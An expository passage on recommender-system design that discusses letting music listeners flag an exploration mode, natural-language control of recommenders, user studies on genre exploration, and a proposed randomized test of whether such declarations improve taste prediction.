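People could also tell the system when they are exploring. A music app might offer a discovery mode and count a song played there as evidence of a listener's taste only if she later returns to it on her own. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) proposes controlling recommenders in ordinary language. A listener could then ask for unfamiliar jazz this evening and her usual music tomorrow, indicating both that she is exploring and for how long.

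Letting people say they are exploring when they make a choice is probably more useful than a general setting, since Deezer users' stated interest in unfamiliar music was almost unrelated to how many new genres they entered. But people who want to explore don't necessarily want the options they know least about. Moscati and colleagues describe studies in which Liang and Willemsen let Spotify users choose how far a genre should be from their favourite one, and how closely the selection should match their own taste. The listeners most actively engaged with music tended to choose genres closer to their favourite. They may have been more interested in extending what they knew than in trying something completely different, although they may already have known the nearby genres.

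Most people will probably not declare when they are trying something. If listeners use the mode for only a tenth of their trials, the other nine tenths will look like ordinary plays, so a platform should not assume that a play outside the mode shows liking. People may also switch the mode on because they are bored.

A platform could test whether the declarations help separate trying from liking by offering the mode to a random half of its users and using their plays to predict what they choose outside it the following month. One prediction would count plays in the mode as normal, and another would give them less weight. If the second is more accurate, the declarations help. A rise in the number of new songs people play would not show this, because the mode also changes which songs they see.
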